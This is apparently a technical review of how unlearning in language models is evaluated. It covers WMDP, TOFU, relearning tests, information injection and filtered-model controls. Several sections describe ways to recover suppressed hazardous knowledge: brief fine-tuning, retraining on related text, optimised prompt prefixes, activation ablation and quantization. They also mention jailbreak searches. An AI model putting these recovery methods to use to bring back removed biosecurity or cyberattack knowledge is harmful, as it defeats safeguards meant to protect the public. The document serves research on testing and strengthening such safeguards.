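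Across the 12 methods, the behavioural and internal gaps have a correlation of −0.13. Ataee and Triantafillou reasonably conclude that the two measures are not interchangeable, but 12 methods are too few to show that the gaps are unrelated, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.48. Seven of the methods also add little information, because three left the model almost unchanged and four severely damaged it. The two kinds of measurement agree much better on general material, where the methods with large internal shifts also had large falls in accuracy.

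A large internal shift does not prove that the model lost knowledge. The weights that matter for a text can change because the model lost the knowledge, because it stopped showing it, or because it now reaches the same answer by another route. On Zephyr-7B, Adaptive-RMU changed the model enough to count as partially localised, but accuracy on WMDP biology only fell from 64.5% to 63.9%. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest using the internal gap to decide which models need more behavioural tests or a relearning test, but do not claim that it predicts damage.

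### How firm the TRIAGE figures are

The accuracy drops for adjacent subjects appear to be based on very few questions. All the scores differ by multiples of 2.5 points for biology and 5 points for cybersecurity, as they would if the tests had 40 and 20 questions. If so, DPO's drop of 6.6% comes from three answers.

Ataee and Triantafillou also publish counts for the full set of adjacent questions. They omit the base model but include ATU, a method that changed Llama-3.1-8B so little that its counts can stand in for the base model's.

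| Model | College biology, out of 144 | Virology, out of 166 | Computer security, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU (almost unchanged) | 111 | 88 | 82 |
| RMU | 107 | 81 | 58 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 102 | 52 | 32 |
| DPO | 108 | 88 | 70 |

With these counts, and with biology and cybersecurity still weighted equally, RMU's adjacent drop is about 19% instead of 27.9%, and its behavioural gap grows from 20 points to about 30. DPO's drop rises to about 9%, which leaves almost no gap. The order of the three methods stays the same.

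After RMU, Llama-3.1-8B lost 24 correct answers in computer security but only seven in virology, whereas the 2024 version of RMU had reduced Zephyr-7B's virology accuracy to chance. Li and colleagues changed three layers of the network directly, while Ataee and Triantafillou trained small add-on matrices in every layer. Ataee and Triantafillou's version lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU accuracy from 60.2% to 51.1%, compared with a one-point fall in the original experiment. A good retain score for RMU on one model is therefore weak evidence of how RMU will affect another model, or even the same model under a different implementation.

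RMU's positive internal gap is uncertain as well. The shift was 7.05% ± 0.32 on forget text and 6.04% ± 1.19 on adjacent text, so the two ranges overlap. All of the gap comes from cybersecurity. In biology, the shift on forget text was slightly smaller than on adjacent text in the main results (5.98% and 6.03%), but larger in a separate check in the same paper (5.66% and 4.81%). The class depends on whether the gap is positive or negative.

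The internal and behavioural measures also use different material. For general knowledge, the internal measure uses text from WikiText, while the behavioural measure uses questions from MMLU. For adjacent knowledge, an appendix describes the text as general bioscience and programming, while the questions cover virology and computer security. This mismatch could explain part of the disagreement between the two gaps.

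A method's class also depends on the model, and only five of the 12 methods stayed in one class on all four models. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, partially localised on both Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. The no-op result probably reflects the settings, because the paper lists a single set for each method, and its disturbance size for RMU is the one Li and colleagues chose for the much smaller Zephyr-7B. Qwen3-32B scored 81.5% on WMDP biology before RMU and 83.0% after, so its perfect retention shows only that the method had not worked.

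The choice of adjacent text can change how precise unlearning looks, even with the same method and model. NPO on Llama-3.1-8B moved adjacent text twice as much as forget text on WMDP (12.24% against 6.06%). On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, it moved forget text by 13.29% and adjacent text by only 0.03%, which looks like perfect precision. But in MUSE, both kinds of text are about the same fictional world, and the model learned them in the same round of extra training before it unlearned one of them. Ataee and Triantafillou found that the adjacent text in MUSE shared more of its most important weights with general English than with the forget text, at one of the three cut-offs they tried. They therefore treat little change in adjacent text on MUSE as weaker evidence of precision than the same result on WMDP.

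### Questions that mix forget and retain material

Scoring forget and retain questions separately still treats every question as belonging to one group or the other. Thaker and colleagues argue that a method can therefore succeed by learning to tell the two groups apart. They looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public collection and found that 82% used separate forget and retain tests.

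The first experiment used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors and then has to forget some of the authors. Each request combined a question about an author to forget with a question about an author to keep. In the paper's example, the first author was born in Kazakhstan and the second in Ghana. A model trained without the forgotten authors invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, as a successfully unlearned model should.

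In this example, a model trained with preference optimization refused the whole request. Liu and colleagues' filter, which corrupts questions it classifies as forbidden, let the whole request through, so the model gave the answer it should have withheld. More often, both systems treated the pair as forbidden and refused. Thaker and colleagues also compared answers about retained authors with the correct text. Both systems scored high when the question came alone and much lower when it came in a pair. Gradient ascent's score changed less, but it was lower to begin with. A ranking based on separate questions could therefore be reversed for people who ask about two things at once.

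In the second experiment, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each multiple-choice MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text used for unlearning. This should, if anything, have made the questions easier, because the right answer was still there and the new option was absurd. The table shows how far accuracy fell. The paper reports the drops as percentages, but they must be percentage points, because it describes RMU's accuracy afterwards as near random.

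| Questions | Base Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B after RMU |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 2 points | 20 points |
| All of MMLU | 12 points | 27 points |

The base model also fell by 12 points, so ordinary sensitivity to odd options explains some of the effect, and unlearning accounts for the remaining 15 points or so. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did even worse, scoring below chance in every subject tested.

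This may happen because RMU disturbs activations on text about hazardous biology, so a single term from that text could trigger the disturbance and spoil the answer to a harmless question. The knowledge is probably still in the model, since accuracy is normal without the added term. But a user loses access to it whenever a question mentions the virus, and an ordinary retain test would seldom include such questions.

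Thaker and colleagues also show how little a method needs to learn to separate forget questions from retain questions. On TOFU, a program that searches each question and answer for the full names of the forgotten authors, and refuses if it finds one, got at least 99.7% on the forget questions and 100% on the retain questions. On WMDP, they found that the first version of Liu and colleagues' filter relied on the subject line that the evaluation software puts above each question. MMLU subjects often contain the word "college", while WMDP subjects do not. With the line removed, the filter sorted only 37% of questions correctly. This criticism may not apply to the later version, which Liu and colleagues trained on synthetic questions.

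Some of the same researchers later built BLUR, a 2025 benchmark for unlearning when forget and retain material overlap. Ataee and Triantafillou cite it as a forerunner of their own adjacent tests because it examines how models behave near the boundary between forget and retain material. They also cite *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, by Ko and colleagues (2025), to support the point that a test with only forget and general material cannot distinguish intended changes from damage to nearby knowledge. Another weakness of MMLU is that it can only detect losses in subjects it covers. It has no subject on veterinary medicine or vaccine manufacturing, for instance, though both are close to virology.

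### What should the model keep?

All these tests treat a loss of accuracy on adjacent questions as damage, but some of those questions may depend on the knowledge the model was supposed to lose. Thaker and colleagues point out that successful unlearning should lower accuracy on such questions. Their example is RWKU, a benchmark in which methods must remove what a model knows about 200 famous people but keep what it knows about closely related topics. The baseline methods could not do both well, and it is unclear whether any method could, because nobody has specified the boundary between the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep.

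For WMDP, Li and colleagues want to keep general biology and general computer security but remove expert-level virology and the groundwork for finding software vulnerabilities. By this standard, losing introductory virology is a mistake, and they describe it as one. But a subject title like "virology" doesn't show whether a question tests knowledge they want to keep or remove, and 240 of the 1,520 biology questions in WMDP's first release are about virology with both harmful and beneficial uses.

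The published scores give some idea of how much of the loss could be legitimate. Suppose a share $s$ of the adjacent questions really does require forgotten knowledge, and that the base model did equally well on those and the others. Perfect unlearning would then bring accuracy on that share down to 25% and leave the rest alone, so

$$\text{accuracy after}=\text{accuracy before}-s\,(\text{accuracy before}-0.25).$$

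For Zephyr-7B's virology score to fall from 52.4% to 25.9%, $s$ would have to be 97%, meaning that almost every virology question in MMLU depends on hazardous knowledge. That is very hard to believe, because Li and colleagues call the test introductory. For computer security, $s$ would have to be 50%, which is also high but less implausible, because knowing how an attack works can help both attackers and defenders.

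The results on Llama-3.1-8B are further evidence that unlearning hazardous biology doesn't have to remove knowledge of virology. RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 69.8% to 32.9%, but the model answered only seven fewer virology questions correctly than the almost unchanged model. If the two kinds of knowledge were inseparable, virology accuracy should have fallen much further. This reasoning assumes that the model lost the biology knowledge it stopped showing on WMDP, which accuracy alone can't establish.

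The right boundary between what to forget and what to keep probably differs between biology and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues think that models could lose some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, without much harm to medicine or defence. They are more doubtful about cybersecurity, where most knowledge helps both attackers and defenders, and they suggest that the biology part of WMDP may be the more useful guide for unlearning. A 20-point loss in computer security could therefore be worse than the same loss in virology, even if more of the computer security loss came directly from forgetting the targeted knowledge.

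Ataee and Triantafillou require that no item in the adjacent material depend on anything the model was asked to forget. They add that no measurement on the model can check this, so people have to decide it when they build the test. For WMDP, specialists would have to sort the 410 questions on virology, college biology and computer security by whether a properly unlearned model should still be able to answer them. This would be much less work than writing the benchmark. The specialists would disagree on some questions, and reporting the score with and without those questions would show how much the disagreement affects it.

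O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models offer another way to estimate how much virology accuracy an unlearned model should lose. If a filtered model does worse on virology than the unfiltered one, the difference is roughly the loss that comes from not having seen the removed documents. An unlearned model that loses much more than this has lost too much. The estimate would be somewhat high, because a filter based on suspect words also removes harmless virology.

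## Does a low forget score show that the knowledge is gone?

A model can score 25% on the forget test because the knowledge has been removed or because it is suppressed, meaning the model still holds it but doesn't show it. The answers look the same in both cases, but a little more training reveals the difference. If the knowledge is only suppressed, training that weakens whatever blocks it should bring back many answers at once, including answers that the new training text doesn't contain. If the knowledge has been removed, the model has to learn each fact again from text that states it, and its accuracy should rise no faster than that of a model that never had the knowledge.

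The main argument for unlearning was that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge a model no longer has. This argument holds only if unlearning removes the knowledge rather than suppressing it. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers fine-tune models they can't download, so a short training run may be enough to restore suppressed knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Imagine a world in which the right answer is 1949, where someone trains the same model and applies the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two worlds the model came from. In symbols,

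$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ is the weights of the trained model, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other. The definition only suits facts that a model can't guess. No test can confirm it fully, because recovering an answer shows that the information was there, while failing to recover it may only mean that the test was too weak.

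### What linear probes miss

In 2024, Li and colleagues reported evidence that seemed to show the knowledge had been removed. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of unlearned models, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. In the first version of the paper, which used the unlearning method CUT, they concluded that the method prevented the model from recalling the knowledge rather than merely masking it.

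They also ran an automated search for a jailbreak, using one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The search succeeded on the base Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

The probe results don't show that the knowledge is gone, because a probe reads activations, while a model stores its knowledge in its weights. Suppose that layer 20 of a model turns "Mercury" into "shortest year", and that an unlearning method scrambles the activations at layer 7 whenever the text is about planets. Layer 20 then never receives "Mercury", so no probe on a later layer can find the answer. A probe on the first six layers finds nothing either, because the answer doesn't appear until layer 20. But layer 20's weights haven't changed, so the answer will return if a little training repairs layer 7. RMU resembles this method, since it changes only three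 layers of the network.

Deeb and Roger make the same objection, noting that probes fail on RMU models that people can still jailbreak. They also cite a study in which hand-written attacks worked on RMU where many automated ones had failed, so the unsuccessful search on Yi-34B was also weak evidence.

### The relearning test

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the lost accuracy comes back. Łucki and colleagues ran one in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). Feng and colleagues report that the model in that test scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% after. Training the unlearned model on five samples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%.

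A very small repair using five samples of material that the model was supposed to keep recovered 94% of the lost accuracy, or roughly 410 more right answers on the full test of 1,273 questions. Those five samples can't contain 410 answers about hazardous biology, so most of the original network must have survived unlearning.

Other cases are harder to judge because the test needs a baseline. If accuracy returns after 500 training steps, this suggests suppression only if a model without the knowledge would have needed many more. Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with counting the steps or samples that recovery takes. The count can also mislead when an unlearning method makes further training slow or difficult. They tested one such method, RepNoise, and eventually reached the same accuracy as when they retrained the original model, but they had to search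 a wider range of training settings than for other methods. A failed relearning test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone unless the researchers tried a wide range of training settings.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

In their own test, which doesn't depend on how long recovery takes, Deeb and Roger unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are unrelated, relearning the date of one event doesn't help a model answer when another happened. If accuracy on the remaining fifth rises, the model should still have held those answers after unlearning.

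They tried this mainly on Llama-3-8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Each fifth contained 157 questions. Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. They limited the strength of unlearning so that retain accuracy fell by no more than 5%.

Their main measure is the recovery rate:

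$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining.

| Facts | When the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major events in the 20th century | Original training | At least 88% |
| MMLU questions, split by broad field | Original training | At least 88% |
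| WMDP questions, with overlapping ones removed | Original training | At least 88% |
| Birth years of people with random names | Extra training just before unlearning | High for RMU, under 35% for the other two methods |

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70%, a model that knows nothing and guesses would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 62%, and the unlearned model would still have kept 81% of the original model's above-chance accuracy. Deeb and Roger also report the best accuracy over several training settings and stopping points, which they chose using the held-out facts. This selection raises the recovered accuracies a little, but it can't explain results of this size.

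Weak unlearning doesn't explain the high recovery rates. On the set of years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25%. As far as the retain test could show, the model had lost its general knowledge, yet retraining still brought back many of the held-out years.

The test also worked on a model that the researchers knew still contained the facts. They first taught the model random birth years with the second half of its layers frozen, so the facts had to go into the first half. They then froze the first half and ran unlearning on the second half alone. Forget accuracy fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned the facts were unchanged. Retraining on some of the birth years raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

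The low recovery rates in the last row of the table are harder to interpret. If the original model knew nearly all of the birth years, guessing would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so 35% is close to the minimum. GradDiff and training on wrong answers may have removed these facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short round of extra training are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks like TOFU, which also teach a model new facts shortly before trying to remove them. A method could remove those facts and still only suppress what a model learned in its original training.

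A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test also can't be used for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removal if the knowledge is hard enough to reach. They still prefer removal because nobody can try every jailbreak, so researchers tend to overestimate how hard the knowledge is to reach.

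### Training on related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether retraining on harmless background text could bring back the answers. They first used gradient ascent to unlearn WMDP material. They then retrained the model on general paragraphs that a language model had written on the topics of 15 test questions, and they made sure that this text did not directly answer any question in the evaluation. After retraining, they measured accuracy on WMDP multiple-choice questions.

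| Text used for retraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.67% |
| Gibberish | 25.05% |
| Related general text in German | 43.76% |
| Related general text in English | 47.79% |

Retraining on gibberish made no difference, so training alone wasn't enough. German text worked nearly as well as English, which suggests that the subject of the text mattered more than its wording.

A smaller experiment shows how retraining on related text might restore unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues taught a model lists of common first names, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, and then made it unlearn the lists. The unlearned model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on extracts that stopped at "Anthony", so the pair never appeared, and tested whether the model would continue with "Mark". After the longest retraining, the model did so in every test if the original lists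 had contained the pair seven times, in 97% of tests if five times, in 23% if three times, and in none if once.

Hu and colleagues explain that unlearning lowers the probability of each word in the forget text but leaves the associations between words in place. Once the model starts writing "Anthony" again, "Mark" follows. Similarly, harmless text about a virus could restore the model's use of the virus's name, which could also bring back the facts associated with that name.

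The team got similar results on TOFU. They retrained a model on questions about a fictional author that mentioned only one of his books, and the model then produced the title of another, *Le Petit Sultan*. Recovery was harder the longer the original unlearning had run, and it also depended on the unlearning method and the test. After RMU, retraining easily restored multiple-choice accuracy but not the ability to complete sentences, which fits the difference between letter and text accuracy that Feng and colleagues found.

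### Rounding the weights

Knowledge can also return without any training. Ataee and Triantafillou cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) showing that quantization can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge. Quantization stores each of a model's weights with less precision to save memory, and people often do it simply to run a model on cheaper hardware.

One likely reason is that unlearning changes many weights only slightly. If a weight was 0.52 before unlearning and 0.54 after it, rounding to one decimal place makes both 0.5, and the change disappears. Larger changes would survive the rounding, but they would probably do more damage to the knowledge the model should keep.

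### Could the test have supplied the answers?

All tests that train the model or add a prompt give it new information. Feng and colleagues argue that researchers may therefore mistake this information for knowledge the model already had, a problem they call information injection. They support this with two experiments and a calculation.

The first experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. TOFU's questions are about fictional authors, so Phi-1.5 could not have known anything about them. Feng and colleagues trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of these multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy on other questions from the same set rose significantly. In a relearning test, a researcher would have taken such a rise as evidence of suppressed knowledge, even though this model had no knowledge of the authors before training.

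Feng and colleagues say the training and test questions are about different people. Their set has ten questions on each of 200 authors, so this is true only if they split the questions by author. Even if they did, the model could have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, or how TOFU's right answers tend to differ from its wrong ones. Either would raise accuracy without adding knowledge about the authors. The experiment shows that any relearning result needs to be compared with a control model that never had the knowledge.

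The calculation concerns attacks that place a prefix before every question. Łucki and colleagues used a prefix of 100 tokens to raise accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate how much information it would take to specify that many answers:

$$1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1430\text{ bits}$$

The model chooses from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 tokens, so a prefix of 100 tokens can carry

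$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1500\text{ bits}.$$

The prefix therefore has enough room to hold the answers. They need even less room than estimated, because the estimate does not account for the questions that a model gets right by guessing. Raising accuracy from 25% to 55% takes a minimum of about 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in total, according to a standard formula from information theory.

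But having room for the answers doesn't mean that the prefix contains them. The search used fewer than ten questions, though answers to others could have reached the prefix indirectly. The search rewards prefixes that bring the unlearned model's activations closer to those of the base model, which can answer many of the questions. It would be surprising if this indirect signal carried hundreds of separate answers.

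In a second, more direct test, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used that copy and seven questions to search for a prefix. When they gave the prefix to the original model, which had never seen the answers, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

This could mean that the prefix carried answers from one model to the other, or that it made a small model better at using what it already knew or at noticing clues in the options. Clues are a serious possibility because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test. A better experiment would train the copy on a scrambled answer key. If the prefix carries answers, it should make the original model choose the scrambled answers more often.

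The objection affects the recovery results to different degrees:

- **The prefix attack** is the most doubtful. Its success appeared under letter scoring and largely disappeared when Feng and colleagues checked the text of the answers, and they have shown that a prefix can raise accuracy in a model with nothing to recover.
- **Related text** on WMDP is also open to doubt. The 47.79% that Hu and colleagues reached is close to what the longest-option rule alone achieves on biology, so the text may have restored the model's ability to use clues. The experiment with names is much stronger, because the retraining text never linked "Anthony" to "Mark".
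- **The five retain samples** hold up better. A model that used option length perfectly but knew no biology would get about 46%. The retrained model got 62.4%, a further 16 points or about 200 questions. Some of the recovery may be regained test-taking skill, but probably not all of it.
- **The held-out years** hold up well. The options are all years, so their length gives nothing away, and practice with multiple choice doesn't reveal dates. A control model would still be useful in case the right year tended to fall between the wrong ones.
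- **Quantization** escapes the objection entirely, because it adds no text, and the rounded weights depend only on the unlearned ones.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. They admit that counting bits measures this only roughly, because nobody knows how efficiently a model stores or uses the information it receives.

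### Models that never had the knowledge

The best control is a model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues had several such models, trained on filtered data, and gave them the same further training as an unfiltered model whose knowledge they had suppressed with circuit breaking.

In one experiment, the further training used the research papers behind the WMDP biology questions. This training teaches the material directly rather than testing whether the models remember it, and the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier safeguards.

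The other experiment further trained both kinds of model on the same general text from WikiText. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but the accuracy of the model with circuit breaking quickly rose again. If WikiText had supplied the answers or taught test-taking skills, the filtered models should have improved too. The returning accuracy must therefore have come largely from what the suppressed model already held, which is the clearest answer to the injection objection, at least for circuit breaking.

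This is less certain for RMU, although the two methods are similar. The experiment with research papers also needs careful interpretation, because the filters removed a good deal of ordinary biology along with the hazardous material. If unlearning had truly removed the hazardous facts and nothing else, the model would still have the background biology, so it might relearn those facts much faster than the filtered models. The WikiText result doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on whether accuracy rises at all.

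One attempt to recover hazardous knowledge also gave a false positive on the filtered models, which had little or none to recover. O'Brien and colleagues searched for small disturbances to the activations that would make a model answer 32 biology questions correctly, then applied them to the rest of the test. This was surprisingly effective on the filtered models under multiple choice, but not under text scoring. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbances taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If the researchers had tried this only on an unlearned model, the higher score would have looked like recovered knowledge.

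Models that suppress knowledge and models that lack it also behave differently when the prompt contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and showed the models each abstract with its question. The filtered models did well, as models that lack the knowledge but can still understand the text should. Models with circuit breaking often failed. An unlearned model that can't answer from a passage it is given has lost the ability to process the subject, so its low forget score is weak evidence about what it still knows.

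With the right controls, a relearning test can estimate how much knowledge survived. Give the same further training to the unlearned model, the base model and a model that never had the knowledge, and call their accuracies afterwards $U'$, $B'$ and $C'$. Then

$$\text{share retained}=\frac{U'-C'}{B'-C'}.$$

If $U' = 60\%$, $B' = 66\%$ and $C' = 45\%$, the unlearned model has retained 15/21 of the knowledge, or 71%. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 60/66, or 91%, because it leaves out the control. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments include all three kinds of model, but most researchers can't afford to train a model from scratch for every subject. Using invented facts costs less, since no existing model has learned them, but it brings back the problem that a model may store recently taught facts differently.

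### When nothing comes back

A broken model may also fail a relearning test. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B by a fixed amount and measured how much forget accuracy returned. The table gives the results in percentage points, with losses estimated from the published relative drops and a starting accuracy of about 57%.

| Unlearned model | Lost in unlearning | Regained in retraining |
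|---|---|---|
| RMU | About 28 | 27.4 |
| Adaptive-RMU | About 31 | 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent | About 31 | 1.2 at most |
| Three methods that barely changed the model | Less than 1 | −0.2 to 0.6 |

RMU and Adaptive-RMU regained almost everything they had lost. The last row helps to rule out injection. If the retraining had taught new answers, the three nearly unchanged models should have improved too, since they still had more than 40% of the questions left to learn, but they gained almost nothing. This control doesn't rule out the possibility that RMU and Adaptive-RMU recovered test-taking skill, which the other three models had never lost.

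Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to about chance on both the forget questions and the rest of MMLU. Retraining hardly raised its forget accuracy, so it looks like the best method in the table if one considers only the last column. GradDiff and LoKU+FILA, which also damaged performance on general text, regained equally little accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that these models appear to resist retraining only because they have collapsed.

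Collapse doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone either. Deeb and Roger recovered held-out years from a model whose retain accuracy had fallen to chance, and more retraining might also have recovered the forgotten knowledge from the collapsed models here. Researchers should therefore measure retain accuracy again after retraining. If general knowledge comes back but the forgotten knowledge doesn't, that is good evidence of removal. If neither comes back, the result shows only that the model is still broken.

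Ataee and Triantafillou also found that the more unlearning had changed a model's internals on forget text, the more the model recovered, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 11 models. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that unlearning barely changed has little to regain. It is still a reason not to treat a large internal change as a sign of thorough forgetting. RMU, for example, made one of the larger changes on forget text, and nearly all of its forgetting was reversible.

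### Are the recovered answers real?

A higher score after retraining doesn't guarantee that the model can explain or use what it has recovered. In a small, informal study posted on an online forum, a researcher looked into this using six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The base model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions.

In one experiment, the researchers trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The RMU model's biology accuracy rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, recovering 92% of what it had lost, while its MMLU accuracy fell by about three points. This is hard to explain by injection, because mathematics problems contain no virology and GSM8K isn't a multiple-choice test. If the result holds up, it is some of the strongest evidence that RMU only suppresses knowledge.

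Mathematics training also raised the scores of a model that had collapsed when unlearned with GradDiff, from 26.4% to 54.1% on biology and from 24.9% to 54.7% on MMLU. The researcher interprets this as a general gain in ability rather than recovered biology knowledge. But MMLU also covers law and medicine, which school mathematics can't teach, so much of the model's knowledge had probably survived the collapse.

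In another part of the study, removing one component of the models' activations recovered accuracy, from 28.0% to 53.9% for the RMU model and from 34.3% to 57.9% for a variant called ILU-RMU. Removing random components had no significant effect. The researcher then had the models write out their answers to questions they now got right, and judged whether the reasoning supported the chosen option.

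| Model and questions | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support the answer | Reasoning contradicts the answer or makes no sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly right | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, right before and after | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly right | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, right before and after | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine. At that rate, about 10 of the RMU model's 26 recovered points would reflect knowledge it could put into words. This estimate is probably too low, because the same models gave sound reasons for only 60% to 63% of the answers they had got right all along. In the base model, only about 7% of answers contained contradictory reasoning. Much of the bad reasoning therefore came from damage to the models' writing rather than from the recovery.

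The samples were small, and the percentages are consistent with about 30 answers per row. At that size, the standard error of the difference between 40% and 63% is about 13 points, so even the larger of the two gaps could be chance. The study also judged explanations, which is a stricter test than checking for a fact. A model can retain the fact that Mercury has the shortest year and still explain the reason badly.

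## What do tests of free-text answers and practical help add?

Four unlearned models could all pick the same wrong letter on a multiple-choice question, and forget accuracy would count them as equally successful. Only their written answers would show how they differ. Suppose each is asked to name the planet with the shortest year. The first prints a row of slashes, which shows that it is broken. The second replies that it can't help with that, so it may still know the answer. The third answers Venus and adds that its year lasts 40 days, which would mislead anyone who believed it. The fourth says it must be the planet closest to the Sun but that it can't recall the name, so it has kept most of the relevant knowledge.

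Real unlearned models differ in the same way. Gu and colleagues asked two of them about Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market because of its heart risks. The RMU model invented a description of the drug, while the NPO model repeated meaningless tokens. An invented description is worse for a patient because it doesn't look wrong.

Written answers can also reveal damage that retain accuracy understates. The table shows the same study's results for Zephyr-7B after it unlearned hazardous biology. The IDK+AP method trains the model to say it doesn't know.

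| Method | MMLU | Correct answers to open questions on world knowledge | Follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 58.5% | 1,591 | 99.0% |
| RMU | 57.5% | 1,597 | 98.4% |
| IDK+AP | 57.5% | 1,502 | 26.6% |
| NPO | 43.7% | 53 | 0.0% |
| GradDiff | 42.6% | 53 | 0.0% |

IDK+AP lowers the model's MMLU score by only one point, but the model then follows instructions only about a quarter of the time. After NPO, the model keeps more than half of its above-chance MMLU score but can hardly answer an open question. Four of the gradient-ascent models in the study each got exactly 53 open questions right, which looks more like a quirk of the grading than 53 facts that all four kept. Open questions can also miss knowledge that MMLU detects, since the NPO model's MMLU score shows that it still holds general knowledge it can no longer put into words.

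### Grading answers with another model

Having people grade the answers is slow when a test has thousands of questions. Liao and colleagues instead use DeepSeek's reasoning model as a judge. It reads each question and answer and scores the answer from 0 to 10 on three aspects.

| Questions | Aspect | What earns a high mark |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Relevance | The answer avoids discussing the content of the question |
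| Forget | Rejection | The answer refuses clearly and gives a principled reason |
| Forget | Helpfulness | The answer suggests a safe related topic |
| Retain | Readability | The text is fluent and easy to follow |
| Retain | Specificity | The answer deals with the question directly and thoroughly |
| Retain | Logic | The answer is consistent and factually sound |

Unlearning quality is the average of the first three marks, and retention quality is that of the last three. The next table compares these averages with the usual accuracies for Zephyr-7B and hazardous biology. PO trains a model to give replies such as "I don't know". TRU, Liao and colleagues' method, trains it to reason about whether a question falls within the forbidden subject and then to refuse politely.

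| Method | Forget accuracy | Unlearning quality | MMLU | Retention quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.0% | 0.00 | 26.9% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 24.0% | 0.00 | 26.9% | 0.00 |
| NPO | 26.6% | 0.06 | 23.2% | 1.09 |
| RMU | 31.2% | 1.93 | 57.1% | 6.48 |
| TRU | 32.7% | 7.01 | 45.8% | 4.19 |
| PO | 39.3% | 2.26 | 31.9% | 1.73 |

The judge's marks rank the study's eight methods in almost exactly the reverse order of forget accuracy. Methods with lower forget accuracy get lower marks for unlearning, except that TRU beats PO on both measures. Liao and colleagues describe the two evaluations as consistent because TRU does well on the judge's marks and is competitive on accuracy, but this consistency does not extend to most comparisons between the other methods.

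The judge's ranking disagrees with the measure of remaining knowledge because they measure different things. Gradient ascent produces gibberish, which is a wrong answer but a terrible refusal. PO produces refusals but leaves more measurable knowledge in the model than any other method in the table. The judge's ranking is therefore useful for choosing a polite assistant, but it is not a reliable guide to what the model still knows.

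Even the relevance score, which should measure leaked knowledge, is unreliable. A string of symbols reveals nothing about biology and should score close to 10, but the judge gave gradient ascent 0.00. It gave the base model, which tries to answer the questions, 0.86. The judge seems to have scored the general quality of the reply. It also isn't given the correct answer, so it has to rely on its own knowledge to decide whether a reply contains hazardous facts.

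*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a judge that receives the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and scores only how much of the answer the reply reveals. For WMDP, it scores replies from 1 to 3 rather than yes or no, which allows for partial answers like the one about the planet closest to the Sun. Such a judge would give gibberish and a polite refusal the same score, as a measure of leakage should.

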